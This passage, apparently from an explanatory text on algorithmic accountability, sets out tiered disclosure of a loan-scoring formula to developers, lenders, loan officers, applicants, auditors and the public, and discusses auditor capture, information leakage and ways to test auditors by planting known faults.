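|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Repayment results and reported errors, by group | Regular data from the lender, without names | Missing a fault that nobody suspects | Share of deliberately planted faults that the developer finds |
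| Deployer (lender) | Intended use, error profile and oversight instructions | Document before purchase, updated with each version | The developer plays down weaknesses | Difference between promised and actual error rates |
| User (loan officer) | Inputs, their sources and known weak points | On screen, before the officer decides | Overreliance | Shares of right and wrong recommendations accepted in test cases |
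| Decision subject (applicant) | Recorded inputs, points for each and realistic ways to qualify | Letter sent with the refusal | Advice that the applicant cannot use | Share of data errors corrected; share of people approved after following the advice |
| Expert (auditor) | Formula, logs, outcomes and access to staff | Secure access under a confidentiality agreement | The lender supplies a different version from the one it uses | Share of past decisions that the auditor can reproduce |
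| Society | Purpose, inputs, error rates and approval rates by group, audit findings and their limits | Public report every year | Nobody acts on the report | Number of faults that outsiders find and the lender fixes |

The timing matters too, since the Austrian energy customer's offer came too late to be useful.

Even a good result on these measurements leaves some uncertainty. If an auditor reruns 300 randomly chosen decisions and every one matches, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the lender treats no more than about 1% of applicants differently.

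Information can also leak from one tier to another, because an applicant may work for a rival or post the letter online. The refused applicant's letter alone would reveal the weights, so the lender cannot give applicants a useful explanation and expect to keep such a simple formula secret. It would do better to assume that rivals know the weights, and to protect personal data and check payslips for signs of gaming. A complex model would be harder to reconstruct from a few letters, so its developer would gain more from tiers.

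### Depending on insiders

The main objection to tiered disclosure is that the public sees the least and has to trust the people who see more. Auditors and regulators may lack money and staff, or become too close to the companies they examine, which critics call *capture*. Cofone and Strandburg concede that every intermediary is another agent with its own interests. Intermediaries may also need expertise in both machine learning and the field in question, such as lending.

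Recent experience supports the objection. Researchers waited months for platform data without a single approval, and METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees.

Publishing everything would not end this dependence, because few people can audit a formula themselves. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish risk assessments and audit reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a searchable library that people can question through an AI assistant. Publication still lets anyone offer an interpretation, whereas in a confidential tier a company, regulator or court chooses who sees the evidence.

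Cofone and Strandburg would choose different intermediaries for different cases. They consider government agencies best suited to checking private companies. Independent auditors can examine companies or governments, but it matters who pays them. Unions or public interest groups could examine a system on behalf of the people it affects, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to them.

Using several intermediaries also helps. If two auditors would each miss a serious fault 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both would miss it only 16% of the time. But auditors who all rely on the lender's goodwill may overlook the same faults.

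A regulator could test auditors by planting a known fault in a copy of the loan formula and publishing how many auditors found it. The public also needs enough information to question a reassuring audit, which is a strong reason to publish outcomes by group instead of giving them only to regulators. If an auditor certifies the lender as fair, but the lender's own figures show it approves 40% of younger applicants and 70% of older ones, a journalist can ask the auditor to explain the difference.

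These measures reduce the risk of capture more than the risk of understaffing. A regulator with full legal access but only two statisticians cannot properly examine a hundred lenders' systems, so a law that gives a regulator confidential reports must also fund the staff to read them.
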